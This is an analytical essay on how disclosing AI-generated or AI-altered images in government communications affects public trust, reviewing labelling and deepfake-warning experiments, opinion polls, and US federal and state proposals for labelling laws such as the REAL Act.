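Studies outside government have found larger losses of trust when AI use is disclosed. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people and organisations lost trust when they disclosed using AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

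Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust after disclosure to reduced legitimacy, because people see the use of AI as a departure from how the work ought to be done. Neither softer wording nor mandatory disclosure prevented the loss, so a press office in the EU can't count on its legal duty to label AI use to protect the public's trust. But they also found that trust falls further when someone else exposes the AI use, which agrees with the CDC experiment.

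Disclosure reduced trust in the professors and designers but not in the CDC. This may be because students and clients expect personal effort and feel cheated when a machine does the work, while few people expect a personal touch in a poster about strep throat. The CDC also had a long-standing reputation that four badges were unlikely to change. A little-known town council might lose more trust, but nobody seems to have tested this.

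In news, how disclosing AI use affects trust depends on the details of the disclosure. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some disclosures lower readers' trust, and that readers who want more transparency may still trust the article less once they get it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, because readers assumed that AI had done everything. When the researchers explained that AI had only helped with the draft, this effect disappeared.

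A notice such as "AI drafted this text and an officer checked every figure" would probably damage trust less than a bare "AI-generated". Changing one word is probably not enough, since the CDC posts lost about as much credibility when labeled "edited" as when labeled "generated". The longer notice also takes up space on a short post.

Labels can even mislead people about the facts. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people science posts with and without an AI disclosure. The disclosure lowered trust in correct information and raised the credibility of misinformation, according to The Debrief. If that result holds up, a health ministry that labels its accurate posts would be at a disadvantage to someone who labels false ones. But this was one modest experiment, and it conflicts with larger ones in which labels reduced belief in false images.

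### How the wording changes belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of those experiments. The research team included David Rand, who questioned the White House's description of its picture as a meme. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI image that fact-checkers had found misleading. The researchers tested how labels affected belief in the post's claim and willingness to share it.

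In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. "AI-generated" on its own did not significantly change whether people would share, like or comment on the post. "AI-generated" was the best label for telling people how the image was made.

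The wording a public body chooses therefore depends on what the label is for. "AI-generated" suits an accurate illustration on a flu poster, since the ministry wants readers to know how the picture was made and to believe the advice. The same label would be a weak correction for a false picture, so an agency that discovers it has published one should say that the picture is false.

Wittenberg and colleagues note that they did not ask what people thought of whoever had posted the image, so their results concern only trust in the message. Some participants said they had missed the label, and more people would presumably miss it in a busy feed. The experiments also took place when generative AI was less familiar, so viewers may react differently now.

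AI labels have less effect on written arguments than on pictures. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not change the size of this effect, although 92% of the people who saw one believed it.

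This result measures persuasion, which can differ from trust. Readers can judge an argument by its reasons, whoever wrote it, but a picture of a flooded street persuades people only if they believe it is a real photograph. An AI label can therefore do a lot to correct a misleading picture but very little to weaken a one-sided policy leaflet. This should discourage anyone who hopes that AI labels will protect citizens from official persuasion.

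### Deep fakes after a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether clearly labelling a deepfake as fake stops it from influencing viewers. They ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a secretly filmed video of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting to taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 for "impossible to say".

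In the second experiment, people who watched the deep fake without a warning averaged 2.14, while those who had first read that this video was a deep fake averaged 0.62. A control group, who heard slot machine noise in place of the confession, averaged −0.29. The warning removed just over 60% of the video's influence. Even participants who believed the warning were affected by the video.

The invented setting may explain part of this. Participants knew nothing about Carter except what the experiment told them, and some may have treated the video as a clue in a story. The groups were also small, with only 34 people in the warned group. But Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found a similar pattern with 1,250 British adults, who read a briefing about a case in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run.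 The warning made people much less likely to think the politician guilty, but they were still more likely to think so than people who never saw the video.

Deepfakes can also damage the reputations of real politicians. In 2021, a team led by Michael Hameleers showed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults either a genuine speech or a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi or the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). Most viewers doubted the fakes, but their opinion of the politicians still dropped. Fact-checks further lowered belief in the videos but did not repair the reputations. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week.

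All three studies measure what viewers think of the person the video discredits, not what they think of its publisher. They suggest that a label does more to keep viewers from being deceived than to protect that person's reputation. If the White House had written "AI-altered" across Levy Armstrong's face, fewer people would have believed she had cried, but some would probably still have remembered her crying.

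Warnings can also make people doubt genuine material. In the second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed some people a real video of Carter's confession after a general reminder that deep fakes exist. These viewers rated his guilt at 1.49 on average, against 2.18 without the reminder. A government campaign that warns people about deep fakes could therefore weaken belief in the government's own authentic footage.

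### When only some images carry a label

Labels may also affect how people judge unlabeled images. A viewer who has seen several images marked "AI-generated" might assume that unmarked ones are real. Psychologists call this the implied-truth effect. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found it in a 2020 study of news headlines, where fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in the headlines that carried them but slightly increased belief in those that didn't.

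In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for the same effect in images. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts each, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. Two of the three groups saw labels on half of the AI images, either "AI-generated" or "misleading". Participants judged whether the events shown had really happened.

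Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. Most of that rise seems to have come from the real photographs, which people were right to believe. The rise was smaller and not statistically significant for unlabelled AI images, where more belief is dangerous. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect on these images, and Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that even a slight effect could matter across millions of posts.

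Platforms can't label every AI image because they can't detect them all, but an agency can label all of its own because it knows how it made them. If the Pentagon labels every AI-made image it publishes, people will be right to infer that its unlabelled pictures are genuine, and the effect becomes useful. But if departments follow different rules, someone who has learned from Pentagon posts that the government marks its AI images may assume that an unmarked White House picture is a photograph. This is a guess, because the German experiment blurred the account names and included no official accounts.

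Suspicion of pictures can also reduce trust in the organisation that publishes them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matched AI image. People who thought the image was AI-made rated the news outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, even when the photograph was real. The researchers conclude that this belief caused the lower ratings, but they couldn't randomly assign beliefs, and people who already dislike an outlet may be quicker to call its pictures fake. The finding gives governments a reason to say clearly when a photograph is authentic.

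### The liar's dividend

People with something to hide can exploit public suspicion of fakes by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The benefit they gain is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno) tested whether politicians benefit from this tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real politicians' scandals, followed by a hypothetical response from the politician.

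The researchers thought a false denial could work either by leaving voters unsure what to believe or by rallying supporters against hostile opponents and media. Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician among voters of different parties, and raised it more than an apology or silence did. A fact-check could remove the gain.

The effect was largely absent when participants saw video of the scandal. Schiff and colleagues reported in 2023 that denials also did not lower general trust in the media. Both results count against predictions that nobody will believe anything. However, the experiments are at least three years old, and someone should repeat them because people who have since watched many convincing AI videos may find "that video is fake" a more plausible excuse.

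These experiments concern a politician who denies a true story. A government's own fakes could produce a liar's dividend only if several other conditions were also met.

- The public would have to know that the government publishes fakes. Fakes that nobody discovers can't change what people expect.
- That knowledge would have to make people doubt genuine material too, such as real body-camera footage or photographs from a detention centre.
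- Somebody would have to gain from the doubt by disputing genuine evidence, and the denial would have to work better than it would have without the official fakes.

None of the five experiments tested these conditions, because no participant saw a government fake first. It is also unclear who would benefit. A government that has published fakes might find its denials less convincing, because people know it is willing to deceive them. Its opponents are more likely to benefit. For example, a defendant could dismiss a genuine police photograph as fake, or a foreign government could do the same with real satellite images. The White House already seems to face some of this pressure, since the spokesperson who defended its memes also had to insist that its pictures of detainees were real.

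### What people tell pollsters

Americans, including many who support the president, dislike official AI fakes. YouGov's *Acceptability of Presidential Actions* (2026) asked 2,255 adult citizens whether various actions by a US president were acceptable. The survey ran on February 2–5, about two weeks after the White House posted the Levy Armstrong picture. About half the respondents saw the item "Posting content about real events that has been altered by AI".

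Only 10% called it acceptable, and 74% called it unacceptable. Of the 40 actions on the list, it drew the most disapproval, tied with withholding disaster aid for political reasons and with banning library books. It was unacceptable to 91% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 57% of Republicans. A similar share of Republicans, 53%, objected to a president refusing to obey the Supreme Court.

People divide more along party lines when they judge particular posts by President Donald Trump. In October 2025, YouGov showed 1,091 adult citizens three AI videos that Trump had posted and asked whether they approved of him posting them.

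| Video | All who disapprove | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump drops sewage on protesters from a jet | 70% | 96% | 72% | 43% (42% approve) |
| Barack Obama is arrested and jailed | 69% | 95% | 73% | 38% (48% approve) |
| Gaza with a golden statue of Trump | 66% | 93% | 71% | 35% (45% approve) |

The difference between the two polls probably has several causes. The February question described an alteration of real events, which sounds like deception, while nobody would take the sewage video for news footage. It also referred to "a U.S. president" without naming one, and people often judge a general practice more strictly than something their own side has done. Only 36% of respondents had seen the sewage video before the poll, and the other two were less familiar.

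Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 87% of Americans, including 79% of Republicans, reacted negatively to an AI image Trump posted of himself as Jesus, according to a Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos poll. Trump later deleted the post. Many people who disliked the image still supported him. About 90% of white evangelical Protestants viewed it negatively, but about 70% approved of his job performance, according to Aaj TV's *Poll shows backlash to Trump, Hegseth religion-related remarks*. Their approval had fallen ten points since February 2025, but that period also included a war, so it is unclear how much the image contributed.

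Other polls concern expectations more than conduct. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that only 22% of 1,036 adults surveyed in July and August 2026 thought AI would make it easier to know what information about the government is true. In *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a Verasight poll of 1,000 Americans in June, 73.7% said election campaigns should always disclose when AI writes or generates their messages. The question did not cover government agencies, but people probably expect at least as much openness from a health department as from a candidate.

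These polls show that people think official fakes are wrong, which makes a loss of trust likely, but none of them measures a change in trust.

### Does undisclosed synthetic media erode trust in government?

The common claim combines several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

- **People find out.** Without this, nothing follows. The CDC experiment suggests that people rarely suspect a polished post, so most undisclosed uses of AI probably have no effect on trust at all. Realistic pictures of public events are riskier because other people took photographs too.
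- **They think less of the agency.** The CDC experiment supports this directly, and the work on professors, firms and designers supports it by analogy. But no experiment has used a false official picture.
- **The loss lasts.** Nobody has tested this for an agency. The damage to Pelosi and Buma faded within a week, but they were the victims of a fake. An agency caught deceiving people has earned its bad reputation, which may fade more slowly.
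- **It spreads to other public bodies.** This is the weakest step. The general warnings about deep fakes show that doubt can spread from one video to another, but Schiff and colleagues found no fall in general trust in the media. Whether a White House fake makes people doubt the weather service is unknown.

The claim is therefore reasonable for an individual agency that is exposed, but unproven for government as a whole. The size of the loss may also depend on what people already thought of the agency. The deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma hurt them most among their own supporters, since their critics already thought badly of them. A widely distrusted agency may likewise lose little trust among its critics and mainly disappoint the people who had believed it.

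A better experiment would use a real agency and a real emergency message, and randomly assign people to see either an accurate AI illustration or an AI picture that changes the facts. Some people would see a label, and some would later learn the truth from the agency or a reporter. Everyone would then rate the post and the agency, and decide whether to follow a new, real warning from that agency and one from a different agency. The researchers would ask again after one week and after three months, and compare supporters and opponents of the current government.

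Such a study would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. Testing two kinds of picture with four kinds of disclosure would require eight groups, or more than 12,000 people, plus extra to allow for dropouts. Detecting an effect as small as the German spillover would take several times more.

An experiment on how an exposed fake affects trust would also be hard to run ethically, because researchers would be attributing a fake to a real public body. Using an invented agency would avoid that problem, but people would have no existing trust in it to lose. A cheaper alternative is to survey the same people regularly about the agencies they rely on, so that their answers before and after the next exposed fake can be compared. Such a survey could not separate the fake's effect from that of other news that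 week, but it would show whether trust changed and whether it recovered.

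## Whether governments should be required to label AI content

No general federal law in the United States requires officials to disclose that AI made or altered a picture. The evidence on trust doesn't settle whether there should be one, because it supports good voluntary policies as much as a statute. A bill is before Congress, and several states have already passed laws for their own agencies.

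### What the REAL Act would require

The *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025), or REAL Act, would bar federal officials from releasing content that generative AI created or manipulated unless it carries a disclaimer. Representatives Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on December 10, 2025, six weeks before the White House posted its altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

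The duty would cover the President, the Vice President and every officer or employee of an agency, including the Executive Office of the President. Courts hesitate to apply general statutes to the President, so it matters that the bill names the President. The bill would not bind members of Congress or federal judges, because the definition of "agency" it borrows excludes them.

The disclaimer must be prominent and in plain language. It must state that generative AI created or manipulated the content, and briefly explain how and with what technology or method. A label on an altered flood picture might read "AI-altered photograph. We used Adobe Firefly to darken the sky and remove a parked car."

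The most valuable part of a labeling rule is the requirement to explain how the content was altered. Someone who used AI to add tears to an arrest photograph would have to write that AI added the tears or publish a false disclaimer. Few press offices would post the picture with that caption, so the rule would probably prevent such pictures more often than it would lead to accurate captions.

The bill has five exceptions:

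- communications not intended for public release;
- classified content, as long as the agency keeps a compliant description to accompany any unclassified version;
- basic graphics and minor adjustments, such as text overlays, brightness and cropping, that don't materially alter the meaning or context, if generative AI made or changed nothing else in the content;
- routine text drafted with AI or other software, if agency staff review it before publication;
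- content unrelated to official duties that an official posts on a personal account.

The last exception applies only if a post meets both of its conditions. Trump's pictures of the Chinese president's welcome and the restored White House column appeared on a personal account but concerned official business, so they would probably need labels if AI made or altered them. This test is much simpler than asking whether the President purported to speak for the government.

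The bill's exception for text is looser than its sponsor, Foster, described. Foster told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Member Day* (2026) hearing that human staff would review text "for accuracy". The bill requires only that staff review it, so a check of punctuation alone might be enough. Chatbots would need a label because nobody reads their answers in advance.

Another weakness is the definition of generative AI, which covers only systems that create or modify content "non-deterministically", meaning that the same input can give different results. Most chatbots and image generators work this way. Some translation and photo-sharpening software returns the same result every time, so an agency could argue that the duty doesn't apply to it.

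The duty would begin 90 days after enactment, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would have 180 days to write rules on the wording and placement of disclaimers. For about three months, each agency would have to decide the wording and placement itself.

Agency heads, the President and the Vice President would each publish an annual audit of their own compliance. If any of them, or the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found a violation, the office responsible would have to retract the content as far as possible, admit the violation and explain what led to it. Where appropriate, it would also publish a corrected version to the same audience.

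After a finding by GAO's head or an inspector general, the office would also have 30 days to produce a plan to comply. If it didn't produce a plan, or didn't follow the one it produced, GAO's head would issue corrective actions for it to carry out within another 30 days. Employees could face discipline, up to dismissal under ordinary civil service law, and contractors could lose their contracts. The bill includes no fines and gives the public no right to sue.

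The committee's chairman, James Comer, called the subject a "huge issue" after Foster testified on December 17, 2025, and no other member asked a question. Modern Action's advocacy page, *Contact Congress about H.R. 6571*, lists referral to that committee as the bill's last recorded action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Maui Now's *Schatz introduces AI-generated content transparency bill* (2026) reported on July 1 on a separate federal proposal, the AI Labeling Act. That proposal would instead place the duties on AI developers and social media platforms, according to the Office of Sen. John Curtis' *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*.

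### State laws

State rules mostly depend on whether a person has checked the content. The New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by State Agencies* (2024), in force since July 2024, requires a disclosure on AI-generated material unless someone in a responsible position has reviewed it. Montana Code Annotated's *Required disclosures by government entities* (2025) has a similar rule but exempts police officers when disclosure might endanger someone or jeopardise an investigation. It took effect on October 1, 2025, according to the law firm Orrick.

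This approach suits text but works badly for pictures, because an official who adds tears to a photograph has already reviewed the result. A second New Hampshire rule would cover such a picture. It bans state agencies from using deepfakes "for any deceptive or malicious purpose" and defines them to include media altered so that a person appears to do something they never did. The Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025) also originally barred government use of AI for a "deceptive or malicious purpose", but the enacted law kept only "malicious". A Montana agency could therefore publish a misleading picture without a label if a responsible official had approved it and nobody could show malice or an attempt at psychological manipulation.

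Kentucky has the broadest labeling duty. Since March 2025, its agencies have had to give a clear disclaimer whenever they use AI "to produce information or outputs accessible by citizens and businesses", according to the Kentucky Legislature's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*. The clause has no exception for human review, so read literally, it requires a disclaimer on a press release that a chatbot proofread. The disclaimer must also include information about any outside AI product used, such as its developer's documentation.

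California came close to extending its existing rule on letters and chatbots to general public announcements. CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026) records that the Assembly passed the bill 73–0 in May 2026. Assembly member Tri Ta, who wrote the bill, then cancelled three Senate committee hearings, and the legislative session has since ended. The final text covered AI used "instead of a natural person" and excluded help with drafting. A press officer who wrote a caption and attached an AI-generated picture might have argued that the bill did not apply because a person was communicating.

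### The argument for a mandate

Supporters of a labelling law can make their case in four premises and a conclusion.

1. People rely on official sources for facts they can't check themselves.
2. They can't reliably tell AI-made or AI-altered content from genuine content.
3. A label lets them judge how far to trust it.
4. Voluntary rules leave too much unlabelled.
5. So the law should require governments to label AI content.

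An opponent of the first premise could object that people rely on some government communications more than others. They plan their day around a National Weather Service forecast, but few look to a White House meme for facts, so a labeling rule for every government account may be too broad. But the White House announces arrests and tells jokes on the same account, and when the government has the only camera at an event, people can't check which kind of picture they are seeing.

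Exposing the arrest picture took only hours, which counts against the second premise, but it depended on having the original. Better detectors may help reporters, but most people won't run one on a post they scroll past.

The third premise is the weakest. A label describes how a picture was made, but people mostly need to know whether what it shows is true. Even a clear warning removes only part of a deepfake's influence. The best reply is that labels can be more detailed, and one explaining that AI added the tears also corrects the falsehood. But that works only if the official knows what is false. If a chatbot invents a reference and nobody notices, even a detailed disclaimer won't correct it, so labels can't replace a duty to check facts.

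The Pentagon's policy gives opponents a good answer to the fourth premise, because it is stricter about realistic images than the REAL Act would be and can change faster than a statute. But a statute can set a minimum and leave the Pentagon free to keep its stricter rules. Departments with no published policy are the greater concern, and one president's revocation ended the federal plan for a common standard. Ta's office argued that without a standard rule, agencies "will disclose AI use inconsistently". That inconsistency could mislead people about unlabeled pictures.

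The argument for mandatory labels is therefore strong for realistic pictures, video and audio, and much weaker for text that a competent person has checked. A mandate on government would also have a precedent in advertising. New York has required advertisers to label AI-generated performers since June 2026, according to Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). It is hard to see why governments should be less open with the public than advertisers have to be.

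### Cartoons, clutter and careful agencies

The REAL Act has no exception for satire. If the White House posted a cartoon of a senator as a crying baby, the required three-part disclaimer would be longer than the joke and tell viewers nothing new. But officials would claim an exception for realistic pictures too, much as the White House called the arrest picture a meme. Congress could still require a label but allow a two-word one on pictures that nobody could mistake for a record of events. OMB probably couldn't make this change alone, because the bill prescribes all three parts of the disclaimer.

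People may also start to ignore labels if they see them constantly. The exception for reviewed text should prevent most of this, since it keeps labels off ordinary press releases, whereas Kentucky's rule would put them on almost everything. But some recent phones use generative AI to fill in detail when they zoom, so an inspector's photograph of a cracked bridge might still need the same disclaimer as a generated picture of a bridge that doesn't exist. Though accurate, that label would lead people to ignore later ones. It would be better to require labels on pictures only where AI changes what a viewer would learn from them.

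Honest agencies could also be at a disadvantage, because they can lose some credibility by disclosing AI use, while agencies that conceal it lose none until someone finds out. A mandate narrows this gap by requiring every agency to label, but even compulsory disclosure can reduce trust, so the gap closes only if concealment is risky. If enforced, the REAL Act's requirement to retract and explain would help careful agencies more than its wording rules.

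Cost is a smaller objection. In March 2026 the Association of Washington Cities (2026) called a proposed duty to disclose AI in dealings with customers an unfunded mandate. California's Assembly appropriations committee expected the cost of Ta's bill to be minor, because agencies could mostly comply by changing settings in existing systems. A village with one clerk and no web designer may find it harder, but a one-line notice is still among the cheaper requirements that legislatures impose on local governments.

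### Enforcing the duty against a President

Under the REAL Act, the President would audit the President's own compliance. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could find a violation, but the clause letting that official issue binding corrective actions is probably unconstitutional under *Bowsher v. Synar*, which makes GAO's opinions only advisory. Civil service discipline doesn't apply to presidents. The Justice Department, which has already called the Presidential Records Act an unconstitutional intrusion on the presidency, would probably object to this law too.

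A labelling duty should survive that objection, but it would still have to be enforced, and the practical way to do that is through staff. An order like the one that bound White House staff in the dispute over presidential records could cover the aides who edit and post pictures, but it wouldn't cover a president who generated and posted an image alone.

Congress could strengthen the bill by putting the duty in a spending law, as it did in 2005 when it required agencies to identify themselves in prepackaged news stories. An agency that published unlabelled pictures would then have to report the violation, as it must for covert propaganda. Congress could also let the public sue. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed voters to sue for information that they argued the law required a lobbying group to publish. Later decisions have made such suits harder,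 but a clear statutory right to know how an official picture was made would give a plaintiff a reasonable chance.

### The alternatives

Governments could instead ban realistic synthetic images from official communications, much as the EU institutions reportedly do. A ban is easy to explain and doesn't rely on labels, which can be cropped out of screenshots. But it would also forbid harmless images, such as a photorealistic view of a planned library, and if it covered only fully generated images, it would miss edited photographs.

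A rule against misleading content, however it was made, targets the harm directly. It would cover tears painted into a photograph by hand and an old photograph with a false caption, which the REAL Act does not cover. But someone has to decide what is misleading, and if the rule applied to every official statement, investigators would have to judge budget forecasts and campaign-season boasts. A narrower rule would avoid most of this problem by barring officials from altering a photograph, video or recording of a real event to show something that didn't happen, unless the alteration is obvious from the picture itself. An investigator could usually apply that rule by comparing the published version with the original.

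A ban on deepfakes by government agencies would face fewer free speech objections than a ban on private deepfakes, because it would restrict only the government's own speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked California's law against deceptive election content, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*. That law restricted what citizens could publish.

Another approach is to sign authentic content, which helps people recognise genuine pictures. The New York State Assembly's *Stop Deepfakes Act* (2025) would require state agencies, where practicable, to attach provenance data to all the audio, images and video they publish electronically. The data would show whether AI created or edited a file and which parts it generated. The bill would also require large platforms to keep and display the data, which addresses the biggest practical weakness of content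 credentials. It passed the Senate 60–1 and the Assembly 141–0, according to the lobbying firm O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026), but it is unclear whether the governor has signed it. The attorney general could seek up to $25,000 for each violation, but normally defends state agencies in court.

The last option is to leave the matter to voters. They are good judges of tone and taste, but they can punish a government only for AI use they know about. Labels would tell them when AI was used, so labelling supports this option more than it competes with it.

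### Three test cases

The options differ in how they treat a White House cartoon of a political opponent, an unlabelled AI translation of a flood warning, and a realistic altered photograph.

| | Cartoon of an opponent | AI translation of a flood warning | Realistic altered photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, as in the REAL Act | Needs a label | Needs a label unless staff reviewed it | Needs a label describing the change |
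| Ban on realistic synthetic images | Allowed | Not covered | Forbidden if the ban includes edits |
| Ban on misleading content | Allowed unless it states a false fact | Forbidden if the translation is wrong | Forbidden, whatever the tool |
| Signing | Confirms a source already known | Little help for text in a post | May show the edit |
| Voters | Can judge it themselves | Act too late | Can act only if someone exposes it |

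Voters are a sufficient check on the cartoon, because they can see that it is a joke and know who posted it. Critics of such cartoons mostly object to officials using a public office to mock opponents, which a label does not address. A neutrality rule like Germany's would address it, and the Hatch Act might too if staff posted the cartoon to influence an election.

The REAL Act could do harm in an emergency. If the National Weather Service posted an accurate AI translation of a warning into Vietnamese, but nobody had reviewed it and the label was missing, the bill would require the service to retract the warning "to the greatest extent possible". A hurried official might take it down before a labelled copy was ready. Congress should let agencies correct an accurate emergency message by adding the label.

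If the Vietnamese translation tells people to stay when the English tells them to leave, a label might make some of them check, but only a competent reader of Vietnamese would have caught the mistake. The bill doesn't require the reviewer to know the language. California's requirement to say how to reach a human employee would be more useful here, because a phone number answered in Vietnamese would help residents more than any description of the software. Elections are no remedy, because the flood would come before the next one and some of the people who need the translation can't vote.

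The altered photograph is the strongest case for legislation, and the narrow ban on falsifying records of real events handles it best. A label leaves the false picture in circulation, and anyone can crop the label out. A false picture could also carry a valid signature. The ban would apply to the Levy Armstrong picture whatever tool the White House used. Labels would still be worth requiring for realistic pictures that the ban allows, such as an invented family on a vaccination poster. The ministry has no reason to deceive anyone in that case, and the public only needs to know that the family doesn't exist.
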